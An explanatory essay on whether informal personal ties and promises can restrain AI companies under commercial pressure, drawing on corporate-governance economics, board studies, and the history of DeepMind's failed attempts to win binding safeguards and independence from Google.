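# Whether informal personal loyalties can restrain AI developers under commercial pressure

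## What an informal check is and how to tell whether it worked

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and sold it to Google in 2014, has described two ways to keep a company from misusing a powerful technology. He calls the first a trustless arrangement, a safeguard meant to work even if nobody can trust the people involved. The second, which he came to favor, is personal trust, which means staying inside the company and relying on its leaders to listen.

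Founders, directors, investors and senior scientists at other AI companies have also often counted on friendship, standing or a promise to prevent decisions they had no legal right to stop. Such ties are easy to keep up while everyone wants the same thing, but harder when the company stands to gain a great deal from something the friend or scientist opposes.

An *informal check* is influence over a company's decision that rests on personal ties, standing or a promise, with no legal power to block the decision or compel another. A *formal power* is a right enforceable through a court, a regulator or the company's constitution, such as a vote, a veto or the power to dismiss. If a chief executive ignores a friend, the friend can protest, resign or talk to a newspaper, but if she ignores a binding vote of the board, the board can dismiss her and a judge can undo what she did.

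How much money or prestige someone has does not determine whether their power is formal or informal. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by 2024 but had no seat on the nonprofit board that controlled the company, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. Its influence over that board had to come from something other than a vote. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 secured a term that would turn their money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business. That term is a formal power because a court will enforce a debt.

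A single scheme can also move from one side of the line to the other. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body to test new AI models for dangerous capabilities. As Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the plan, laboratories would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later they would have to pass the tests before selling in the United States. A laboratory that skipped the voluntary stage would risk some embarrassment, while one that failed the compulsory stage would lose the market. (The proposal also makes clear that Hassabis has not given up on formal rules altogether, whatever he thinks of them inside a company.)

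*Commercial pressure* is the gain from going ahead or the loss from holding back. Its sources include revenue, investors' demands, rivals' releases and large customers' terms. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. Even a false rumour can create this pressure. OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar, according to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

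### Who can legally decide

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or directs its management, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way* explains that shareholders normally elect the directors and can sue them, and that some major transactions need shareholders' consent. Shareholders cannot run the business themselves. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who makes most decisions under its authority.

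Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board that gives a risky product proper thought is therefore fairly safe in court whether it approves the product or delays it.

Both companies' businesses are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. A cautious board can cite that duty to defend its decisions, but a citizen who thinks the directors have sacrificed the mission for profit can't sue. Section 367 of the Delaware Code limits such suits to shareholders with large enough holdings, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, puts the threshold at 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of them.

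When an AI laboratory belongs to a larger company, the parent company makes the final decisions. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running the unit, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis told staff that he wanted room to "help influence what is to come", which he must now do without making the daily decisions.

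The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns about 26% of the business. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who campaign for closer regulation of the company, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this control comes from a separate special share. They say the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still choose nearly all of the board, and that it has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase the company's articles don't define.

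In practice, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds, but it has to step in to do so.

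Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, appoints and removes four of the seven directors. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, and ordinary shareholders hold the remaining 49.9% (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors it elects (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on the release of a dangerous model.

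Gaps like that one leave the most room for informal checks. When the rules do not specify who must approve a release, the outcome depends on whom the chief executive chooses to ask.

### How someone without a vote can still change a decision

In a hypothetical AI laboratory, the chief executive wants to release a model in March, a few weeks before a rival releases its own. An old friend who helped her found the laboratory, but now holds no position there, thinks the safety tests need until June.

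He can try to persuade her. Suppose he shows her a test in which the model wrote working attack code for hospital software. She had not understood how bad the result was, so she moves the date. This kind of persuasion depends on the decision-maker being unsure or badly informed. It does little if she already knows about the attack code and has decided that March is worth the risk.

Hearing about plans early may help him more than having a good argument. If she mentions the March date in November, before the sales team has promised it to anyone, she can still delay it easily. By the time he reads about it in the press release, it is too late to discuss. Early notice also lets him alert someone who does have a vote, perhaps a director who would otherwise have seen only the final plan. But she can stop telling him things at any time without breaking a rule.

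Reputation can also restrain her. The researchers she hopes to hire admire him, and some would go elsewhere if he told them she had cut the tests short. She might wait until June for that reason alone, even if he never threatened anything. This works only as long as the people whose opinion she values agree with him. Investors who prize speed may think better of her for going ahead in March.

He may also be able to call in a favour. Two years ago he talked a nervous investor out of leaving, and she said she owed him one. Now he asks for three more months and she gives him six weeks. Economists study unwritten promises like hers as relational contracts, which people keep because they would lose a valuable ongoing relationship by breaking them.

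Last, someone can threaten to leave or to withdraw money. Say that the friend has pledged to invest in the next funding round and will pull out if the model ships in March, and that the chief scientist says she will resign too. Whether this works depends on what the chief executive would lose and on whether she believes them. Suppose that releasing in March is worth $200 million to the company and that losing both people would cost it $500 million. If she puts the chance that they will really go at 30%, the threat has an expected cost of $150 million and she releases the model. At 50% the expected cost is $250 million, and she waits. (This assumes that she cares only about the money, which in a friendship she presumably does not.)

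Someone who carries out a threat to leave an AI developer loses every other kind of influence over it. Threatening to leave is therefore hard for people who stay because they think having a say inside the company does more good than insisting on binding rules, and the chief executive knows this.

The same threat can also push a company towards profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with large interests in a company's future profits. AI companies depend heavily on scarce researchers and on computing power from big technology firms, so these groups can do a lot of damage by leaving. The chapter's main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when staff and Microsoft got the dismissed chief executive reinstated. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from shareholders but not from anyone else with equity.

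### Loyalty to whom

Someone at a company may be loyal to a person, to a group of colleagues or to the mission. People speak of these loyalties as if they were one thing, and in ordinary times nobody needs to tell them apart.

In the invented laboratory, a safety researcher shares the friend's doubts. The chief executive hired her when nobody else would, and she does not want to embarrass the chief executive. Her team wants a March release because its members hope to sell shares afterwards. She joined because the company's charter puts safety first. Out of loyalty to the chief executive, she would raise the matter in private and then drop it; out of loyalty to the team, she would say nothing; and out of loyalty to the mission, she might go to the board. All three loyalties are sincere, but only her loyalty to the mission is likely to restrain the company.

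An informal check works only if the decision-maker cares about the person who objects. The objector's loyalty to the decision-maker often weakens the check, because it gives the objector a reason to keep quiet or to defend the release to outsiders afterward.

Formal powers also have this problem, because people hold them. Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's share prospectus, which describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The group has stayed together since it left OpenAI in 2020. The arrangement assumes that the founders' loyalty to each other will remain compatible with their loyalty to the mission. A founder who came to see a conflict between the two would have to persuade three of the others or break with the group. Frazier made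 a similar point about the trust, calling the choice of five people to oversee such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### Five questions for each case

To find out whether a tie restrained a company, one has to ask the same things each time:

1. Who had the legal power to decide, and who could have overruled them?
2. What could the tie do, and through which channel?
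3. What did the decision-maker stand to gain by going ahead, or lose by holding back?
4. What did the decision-maker decide?
5. Would the decision have been different without the tie?

An informal check worked if it changed a decision that the decision-maker had a commercial reason to make. If a chief executive drops an unprofitable product because a friend dislikes it, she gives up no profit, and her choice doesn't show what she would do with a profitable one. If someone with a veto also objected, the friend's objection may not be what changed the decision.

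The fifth question is the difficult one, because nobody can rerun the decision without the friendship. Some evidence can help, such as emails or drafts that record what the company planned before the objection. Somebody outside the circle may have made the same argument earlier without changing the decision, which suggests that the tie mattered more than the argument. A competitor under similar pressure but without such a tie may have gone ahead.

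A late release can look like caution from outside, so it also helps to look for more ordinary explanations. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule in August 2026, and some people at the company told Axios that low morale was part of the reason. Many informal checks will also succeed only partly. The friend in the invented example who asked for three months and got six weeks did change the decision, but whether six weeks was enough depends on the tests.

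### Successes that nobody hears about

An informal check that works usually leaves no public evidence. For example, a chief executive might take a phone call, postpone a release and tell the staff that the model needs more polish. Failures are more visible because somebody may resign, sue or talk to a reporter, so the public record overrepresents them.

The distortion can be large. Suppose people inside AI companies make 20 private attempts to hold something back, and half of them work. If one of the 10 successes and eight of the 10 failures become public, an outsider will see one success in nine attempts and put the success rate at 11% when it is really 50%.

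Many failures are silent too, so we can't assume that there are many hidden successes. An adviser whom nobody listened to, for example, may stay on and never mention it. Insiders' own accounts tend to overstate success, since a person who gave up binding safeguards in exchange for personal influence has every reason to believe that the trade was worthwhile. Mallaby's book, an important source on DeepMind, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The book is therefore valuable evidence of what he thought, but weaker evidence of what his influence achieved.

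The hidden successes are also probably concentrated in cases where giving way cost the company little, though this is hard to show. A chief executive will more readily grant a friend a small delay than turn down a large contract, and a refused contract is harder to keep secret. If so, the public cases understate how often personal ties matter in general but are less misleading about what happens under heavy commercial pressure.

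Formal powers can also work unseen. A manager who expects a veto may never propose the plan, which makes the veto look unnecessary. Private votes do not always become public either. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because companies do not have to publish much about it.

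## When unwritten promises hold: economics and studies of company boards

In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002) gave a condition, which can be checked with numbers, for when a relational contract holds. A relational contract is a promise kept for the sake of the relationship. They found such contracts throughout business, even where a formal contract seems to cover everything. The contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers ran to 1,700 pages and still had important gaps, which the two sides filled with informal agreements.

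### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose the chief executive of the hypothetical laboratory has promised her friend not to release the model until June. His friendship is worth $10 million a year to the company because he brings in recruits and reassures investors. If she breaks the promise, the company makes a one-off gain but loses his help permanently.

Call the one-off gain G and the yearly value of the relationship V. The third quantity, d, is the weight she puts on next year compared with this one. If d is 0.9, then $10 million next year counts as $9 million today, the same sum a year later counts as $8.1 million, and so on. All the future years together come to V × d/(1 − d), so she keeps the promise if

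G ≤ V × d/(1 − d)

With V at $10 million and d at 0.9, the right-hand side is $90 million. She will therefore turn down a gain of $50 million, but not the $200 million that the March release was worth in the earlier example.

This assumes the friendship could go on forever. Baker and colleagues note that such models can also describe parties who "die together at a random date". If the relationship has only a 70% chance of surviving each year, perhaps because she may lose her job or the company may be sold, d falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The limit drops to about $17 million, so she now takes the $50 million as well.

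| Chance that the relationship survives each year | d | Largest gain she will turn down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.90 | $90 million |
| 90% | 0.81 | $43 million |
| 70% | 0.63 | $17 million |
| 50% | 0.45 | $8 million |

V includes only what she could not get elsewhere. If the friend's help is worth $30 million a year and a good recruiting firm could supply $20 million, V is $10 million. If a better firm could supply $27 million, V is $3 million and the limit is $27 million, even though the friend is just as helpful. Baker and colleagues show that even a mediocre alternative can make a much better relationship impossible to sustain, because whoever breaks the promise can turn to that alternative.

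The condition also has to hold when the gain from breaking the promise is largest. If that gain starts at $10 million and doubles every year while V and d stay the same, the promise holds for four years, up to $80 million, and fails in the fifth, at $160 million, even though neither person has changed. The friendship would have looked solid for the first four years, which is a reason to be careful with evidence from the early years of a fast-growing company.

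Both sides must be able to tell when someone has broken the promise. They don't need proof that would satisfy a court, which is the great advantage of relational contracts over formal ones. But Baker and colleagues warn that both sides often need to understand such agreements clearly. The chief executive's friend will know if she breaks a promise to tell him about every release three months ahead, but he may never know if she breaks a promise to take safety seriously.

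Whether a buyer keeps a promise also depends on who owns the work. Suppose he has promised $95 million for work worth $100 million to him and $60 million to anyone else. If the maker is his employee, he already owns the work and saves the full $95 million by breaking his promise. An independent supplier could withhold the work, so he would have to bargain with her. If they split the difference between $60 million and $100 million, he would pay $80 million and save only $15 million. A buyer who breaks promises only when it saves him more than $90 million would therefore cheat the employee but not the supplier.

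Founders who sell their laboratory to a larger company move from the supplier's position to the employee's. (Independence has costs as well. The supplier may waste effort on making her work attractive to other buyers so that she can bargain harder, and Baker and colleagues find that some promises are easier to keep inside a single firm.)

People are often more honest than this calculation implies. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* lists four experiments in which people kept informal agreements although they could have profited by cheating. In *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, Krupka, Leider and Jiang also found that people largely kept their promises, even when doing so left them worse off.

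In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2024) ran a laboratory market in which employers promised wages to attract workers. Employers rarely paid the promised wages when nothing bound them to. An honest chief executive might well give up more than $90 million to keep her word, but nobody has run the experiment with $200 million at stake.

### Leaving, speaking up and staying loyal

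The formula treats the friend's withdrawal as automatic. In practice he has to decide whether to leave.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or complain from inside (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more inclined to complain first. He thought voice works best when people can leave but do not do so at the first disappointment. Managers can ignore complaints from people who have nowhere else to go, and may never hear from those who leave at once.

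Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained loudest, had switched to the trucks. An AI laboratory could become less careful in the same way if its most worried researchers keep moving to a more careful rival.

Staying also has dangers. Several officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in President Lyndon Johnson's administration, hoping to moderate its policy. Hirschman, drawing on an account by the former official James Thomson, described how the administration accommodated their dissent. George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate. He could feel that he had done his duty, and his colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, while the war continued. Because everybody knew what Ball would say, they could discount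 it in advance.

Hirschman thought that such people resign too rarely and too late. Each can tell himself that the policy would be even worse without him, and the worse the policy gets, the more important it seems to stay. The same reasoning supports staying at an AI company to influence its decisions. Leaving also doesn't protect a worried researcher from the harm she fears, because a dangerous model would affect her whether or not she still worked there.

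### How a group's threat to leave can fall apart

A group can make a stronger threat than a single friend can. Suppose ten researchers agree to resign together unless the chief executive waits until June to release a model. She can ship it with any three of them, so the threat works only if at least eight leave. Each would give up $5 million to have the release delayed, but none wants to lose a good job if the release goes ahead anyway.

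She can visit the researchers one at a time and offer each of them money to stay, rather than bargain with the group.

The last researcher on her list has the strongest position. If two colleagues have agreed to stay and seven have refused, the tenth decides whether the model ships, and he will want more than $5 million. With $200 million at stake, she will pay it. But the researcher she visits just before him can predict this. If he refuses, she will pay the tenth and the model will ship anyway, so he may as well accept a small bonus. The same reasoning applies to each researcher before him, so the first three she visits accept very little. The other seven can no longer stop the release, so they have no reason to resign.

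The collapse depends on her having enough time and on the researchers expecting one another to give in. Real colleagues may refuse out of loyalty to each other, or because they find the offer insulting. A group can also protect itself by signing in public, so that backing out is embarrassing, or by finding another employer who will take everyone. OpenAI's staff had both protections in November 2023, when they signed a public letter and had jobs on offer at Microsoft.

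Companies often start paying people to stay long before any dispute. A researcher whose shares will become hers over the next three years loses money by resigning today, even if nobody has offered her a bonus to stay.

### The right to decide and actual control

A friend with no vote sometimes has more influence over a board's decision than a director does. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she has to spend time finding out whether his plan is good. If she hasn't done so, and their interests roughly agree, she does best to approve whatever he proposes.

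Suppose a board has a 20% chance of understanding a proposed release for itself, and the chief executive has a 90% chance. The board makes its own choice 20% of the time. The chief executive gets her way when she understands the release and the board doesn't, which happens in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough to act. If a race with a rival halves the board's chance of understanding the release, the chief executive gets her way 81% of the time, even though the board's legal powers haven't changed.

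Aghion and Tirole say the causes of this shift include urgency and overload, where a superior has too many decisions to look into. They remark that directors who wait for the finished annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it.

An informal adviser can have real authority without any formal authority. If the chief executive is overloaded and her friend is the one who has read the safety tests, she may follow his advice. His authority lasts as long as she believes that he wants roughly what she wants. If he opposes a $200 million release, she has good reason to stop believing that, and she can then read the tests herself or ask somebody else.

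Someone with a veto does not need to be so well informed. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who knows that one of the possible plans would harm her but cannot tell which. She can refuse to approve any plan until the subordinate shows her that his is not the harmful one. Similarly, a director who understands nothing about attack code can vote no until someone explains the test results to her. The friend can ask for the same explanation, but the chief executive is free to ignore him.

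But people hide things from those who can veto their decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from his superior's tells her less when she has the final say. The chief executive may therefore tell her friend about the March date before she tells her board.

### What friends on a board do

Company boards constantly face this problem, since they are supposed to both advise and supervise the chief executive. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira (2007) used a mathematical model to show why shareholders might prefer a friendly board, one whose directors have social ties to the chief executive.

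Suppose, for illustration, that good advice is worth $10 million to the chief executive and a veto of her plan would cost her $25 million. A strict board that knew everything would veto the plan 60% of the time, at an expected cost to her of $15 million, so she tells it as little as she can. A friendly board would veto it 20% of the time, at an expected cost of $5 million, so she tells it everything and takes the advice. The friendly board therefore stops more plans than the strict board, which knows too little to stop any.

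Adams and Ferreira had no data, but James Westphal (1999) had already found some support for the idea that friends give more advice. For *Collaboration in the Boardroom*, he surveyed 243 chief executives and 564 outside directors. Chief executives with more friends on the board sought and received more advice, and companies where this happened tended to perform better afterwards. He did not find that friendship reduced supervision, but he relied on what participants told him, and directors who go easy on a friend may not notice they are doing it.

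Researchers who studied what boards did, instead of asking directors, found weaker supervision where directors had social ties to the chief executive. In *It Pays to Have Friends*, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim (2009) studied America's Fortune 100 companies between 1996 and 2005, looking for ties such as a shared university, military service or home region. By the usual test, which considers only financial and family ties, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were once Hwang and Kim also counted social ties. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to results and were more likely to dismiss a chief executive who performed badly.

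A comparison like this can mislead, because a powerful chief executive may get both a large salary and a board full of friends. In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate (2012) found that powerful chief executives did get more directors with ties to them. To avoid this problem, they used data on the S&P 1500 companies to study what happened after directors died or retired, which changes the number of ties on a board for reasons that usually have little to do with the company's performance. They concluded that ties to the chief executive reduced a company's value, especially at companies with few other safeguards. Companies with more of these ties also made more acquisitions that lost money for their shareholders.

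In *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions* (2015), Breno Schmidt measured how the buyer's share price moved when it announced a takeover. Friendly boards were associated with better returns when the chief executive was likely to need advice, and with worse returns when she was likely to need supervision. At an AI developer, a chief executive who does not understand a safety test needs advice, but one who understands it and wants to release the model anyway needs supervision, and friendship seems to do harm in that case.

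Auditing a company's accounts is probably the closest thing in this literature to checking a model before release, since both involve looking for bad news that the chief executive would prefer not to hear. In *The Audit Committee: Management Watchdog or Personal Friend of the CEO?*, Liesbeth Bruynseels and Eddy Cardinaels (2014) studied the board committees that oversee companies' accounts. Committees with friendship ties to the chief executive bought less auditing, and their companies manipulated reported earnings more. Their auditors were also less likely to report weaknesses in the company's controls. Ties from professional contact did not have these effects.

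Directors and executives may be loyal to a chief executive more out of gratitude for a job than out of old friendship. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, by Vikramaditya Khanna, E. Han Kim and Yao Lu (2015), found that fraud was more likely, and detection less likely, when the chief executive had appointed more of the top executives and directors. Shared schools, former employers and clubs made no significant difference. *Co-opted Boards*, by Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen (2014), similarly found that boards supervised less when more of their directors had joined after the chief executive took office, even if those directors were formally independent. Who chose the directors may therefore be a better guide to a board's independence than who their friends are.

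None of these researchers studied a decision about safety. They mostly judged boards by pay, dismissals, share prices and accounts, which show whether directors protect shareholders. Shareholders may want a model released in March, and a board that supervises strictly on their behalf might dismiss a chief executive for waiting until June. Share prices also provide little information about a disaster that has not happened yet.

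The studies also concern directors, who have votes. They suggest that friendship can weaken a formal power, but they do not test whether a friend without a vote can restrain a chief executive. Westphal's finding about advice comes closest, but he did not examine whether anyone gave up a profitable plan because of the advice.

### Whether asking for a contract destroys trust

If friendship weakens supervision, the obvious remedy is to combine it with binding terms. But someone who prefers personal trust to arrangements that don't depend on it, as Hassabis came to, could object that asking for binding terms undermines that trust, because it suggests that you expect the other side to cheat.

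Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan ran an experiment in 2002 that people often cite for this view. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes the set-up. One player received $8 and could keep it or hand it to a second player, which tripled it to $24. The second player could then split the money evenly, $12 each, or keep $20 and return $4. The first player could therefore expect to gain from handing over the money only if they thought the chance of an even split was above 50%.

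Malhotra and Murnighan told some of the players that their partner had chosen a binding contract, and all of these players handed over the money. After two rounds they learned that their partner had now rejected the contract, and the share who handed over the money fell to about 40%. Among players who never had a contract, about 86% handed over the money at the start, and this share did not fall in the same way in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that people with a contract attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract and so learned nothing about the partner's character.

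The experiment is weaker evidence against binding terms than it first appears. Trust was highest while the contract was in force and collapsed when the partner turned it down. A player who hears that her partner no longer wants to be bound has good reason to worry. The result does suggest that a failed attempt at binding terms can leave people worse off than if they had never tried. Krupka and colleagues found something similar when they let people renegotiate their promises. A successful renegotiation made people more trustworthy, while a rejected one weakened the norm of keeping promises.

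Evidence from real companies mostly favours combining formal contracts with informal trust. Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, surveyed managers about how they bought information services. Managers with more customised contracts also relied more on trust and cooperation, and the combination was associated with better results.

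In WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, Zenger explained that when two parties put everything they can in writing, they have less to take on trust and can more easily trust each other about the rest. Managers who say they never look at the contract may not need it now, he said, but it may have been vital when the relationship began.

A survey like this cannot show that the contracts caused the trust, since companies that get on well may find it easier to agree on detailed terms. Still, if contracts usually damaged relationships, close partners would probably avoid them. *Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms*, which covers 52 agreements to develop technology jointly, found that firms that frequently made such deals wrote more detailed contracts and were more likely to include penalties.

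The kind of contract term also matters. *Trust and Collaboration in the Aftermath of Conflict* (Malhotra and Lumineau, 2011) examined 102 disputes between firms. Terms meant to control the other side made the firms doubt each other's goodwill and made them less likely to keep working together, while terms that set out who would do what made them more likely to continue. This is a problem for anyone who wants to restrain an AI company with a veto, which is plainly a controlling term. A right to see test results before a release might cause less offence.

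Industry conditions matter too. Bozovic and Hadfield (2012) interviewed people at about 30 businesses and found that partners in stable, traditional industries put little effort into detailed contracts and relied on reputation and repeat business, but that the pattern was different where innovation was rapid. *The effectiveness of contractual and trust-based governance in strategic alliances*, which pools data on more than 15,000 alliances, found that contracts work best when the business environment is moderately or highly uncertain and the partner's behaviour is fairly predictable. AI certainly meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second will depend on the people involved.

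Bartling and colleagues directly tested the relationship between trust and enforcement. In their market, seven employers and ten workers traded for 15 rounds. In every version of the market, workers could do less work than they had agreed to. Before trading began, the researchers showed some employers examples of trustworthy workers from earlier sessions and showed others examples of untrustworthy workers.

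When wage promises were not binding and nobody could identify a previous partner, this early difference in trust had no effect. The trusting employers broke their promises like everyone else, and even workers who would have repaid a generous wage with hard work soon stopped doing so. When wage promises were binding, trust helped at first, but the benefit faded. Trust produced large and lasting gains only when employers could also keep track of how each worker had behaved. Even then, much of the benefit disappeared towards the end of the session, when there was little future cooperation left to protect.

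## DeepMind's founders and Google: from binding safeguards to personal trust

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it four years later for a reported $650 million, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. Facebook had also wanted to buy it, so the founders could negotiate conditions as well as the price. Google promised to keep DeepMind's technology out of weapons and to set up a board to oversee its safety.

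Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article for the magazine 1843, that the two companies had signed an agreement putting an ethics board in control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) if DeepMind ever built it. AGI means AI that can match people at almost any mental task. The agreement appeared to give the board a large formal power, but Google now owned DeepMind outright. A contract between a parent company and its subsidiary is hard to enforce against the parent, because the parent chooses the people who would have to sue.

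The founders spent years trying to get something sturdier. Mallaby tells most of the story in his biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

### One meeting at SpaceX

The safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The meeting failed, and the founders did not get the outside oversight they had bargained for. By the end of the year Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, was helping to found OpenAI as a rival.

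People who understand AI well enough to supervise it often have their own plans for it. A director of a Delaware company owes it a duty of loyalty and could be sued for using the seat to prepare a competing business, but an outside adviser usually owes no such duty. After its experience with Musk, Google had reason to be wary of showing DeepMind's work to well-connected outsiders.

### A board of nine

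That same month Google announced that it would become part of a new holding company, Alphabet. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, would run Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai would take over Google.

DeepMind's founders proposed that their laboratory have its own board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A great deal depended on who chose the independents. If the board decided by majority, Alphabet would need five votes, so in a dispute with DeepMind it would have to win over two of the independents. If each independent were equally likely to vote either way, Alphabet would win half of these disputes. If one of them always sided with Alphabet, perhaps because he hoped for another appointment there, Alphabet would need only one of the other two and would win 75% of the time.

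Page supported the idea, and in 2016 the negotiators produced a term sheet. A term sheet outlines the main points of a deal before the contract is written, and it is usually not binding. Pichai then refused to let DeepMind leave.

Pichai was probably reluctant because he would have been giving up control of Google's most admired laboratory just as it began to look valuable. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, and Pichai was telling shareholders that AI would be at the centre of everything Google did next.

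Page could have insisted on the plan, since he and Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, together held a majority of Alphabet's votes. But he had stepped back from the daily business, and though he wished DeepMind's founders well, he gave them little attention. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Page had formal authority but Pichai had real authority. Supporting the plan had required nothing of Page until then. To help DeepMind now, he would have had to study it closely enough to overrule the man he had just chosen to run Google.

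Page's goodwill probably helped the founders get their term sheet, which is more than most subsidiaries could expect. But they had built up trust with Page, and the decision had passed to Pichai. A vote on a nine-member board would have survived that change.

### Money to walk away with

The founders then looked for a way to pay for independence themselves. They planned to raise $5 billion, of which LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion. They never openly threatened to leave Google, but that much money would have made leaving possible.

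Because the threat was unspoken, the founders could go on working with Pichai as colleagues, and he could make concessions without appearing to give in. But an unspoken threat is easier to ignore, because nobody has set a deadline or stated the consequences, and the people making it can drop it without embarrassment.

Google also had considerable bargaining power because it owned DeepMind's software, patents and name. If the founders had left, they could have taken only the people who chose to follow them, and they would have had to pay for their own computers. In 2018 a second term sheet provided for $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year. At that rate, the $5 billion the founders hoped to raise would have lasted three years and four months, and Hoffman's pledge alone would have lasted eight months.

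The size of the 2018 figure suggests that Google was willing to pay a lot to keep the founders happy, perhaps partly because they might leave, but this term sheet fell through too.

The talks continued for another three years. In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google had called them off and that DeepMind had told its staff in April (*Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*). The founders had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI.

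DeepMind had become more dependent on Google in the meantime. Its accounts for 2019 show that its parent waived about £1.1 billion of debt. This put the parent in a strong position to decline a request for independence and gave the founders little reason to call it ungenerous.

The founders' loyalty to one another was also under strain. Hassabis had known Suleyman since they were young, through Hassabis's brother, and they had gone through the negotiations together. In 2019, after staff complained that Suleyman bullied people, DeepMind took away most of his management duties. Suleyman later accepted that he had driven people too hard. He moved to a policy job at Google and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Friendship had helped keep the founders united in the negotiations, but it did not protect Suleyman's job once his presence was hurting the laboratory. His departure also left Google with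 fewer founders it had to worry about losing.

Pichai had a strong commercial reason to keep control of DeepMind, and he kept it despite these ties. The founders came away with two term sheets and no contract. They ran their London laboratory with considerable practical independence for years afterwards, which had some value, but Google was free to withdraw it.

### Why Hassabis came to prefer trust

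Hassabis drew a different lesson from the talks, telling Mallaby that "safety isn't about governance structures" and that a board probably wouldn't do the right thing at the critical moment. He also didn't think a safety charter would help much, since people who write firm rules years in advance will probably set the limits in the wrong places. So he decided to shift his energy from negotiating safeguards to earning Google's trust.

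This view has considerable merit. DeepMind's founders could not have written good rules for chatbots in 2014, because nobody had yet built a good chatbot. A rule drafted then might have banned harmless research and missed the products that later caused the most worry. Someone who is present when a problem comes up can respond to the facts at the time. Even very long contracts leave gaps, as General Motors and its union found.

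Staying inside a company can also give a founder influence over more of its research than independence would. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. If he had won independence in 2018, he would have controlled the safety of DeepMind's models but had no say over Google Brain's. A binding safeguard for half of Google's AI research might have done less good than some influence over all of it.

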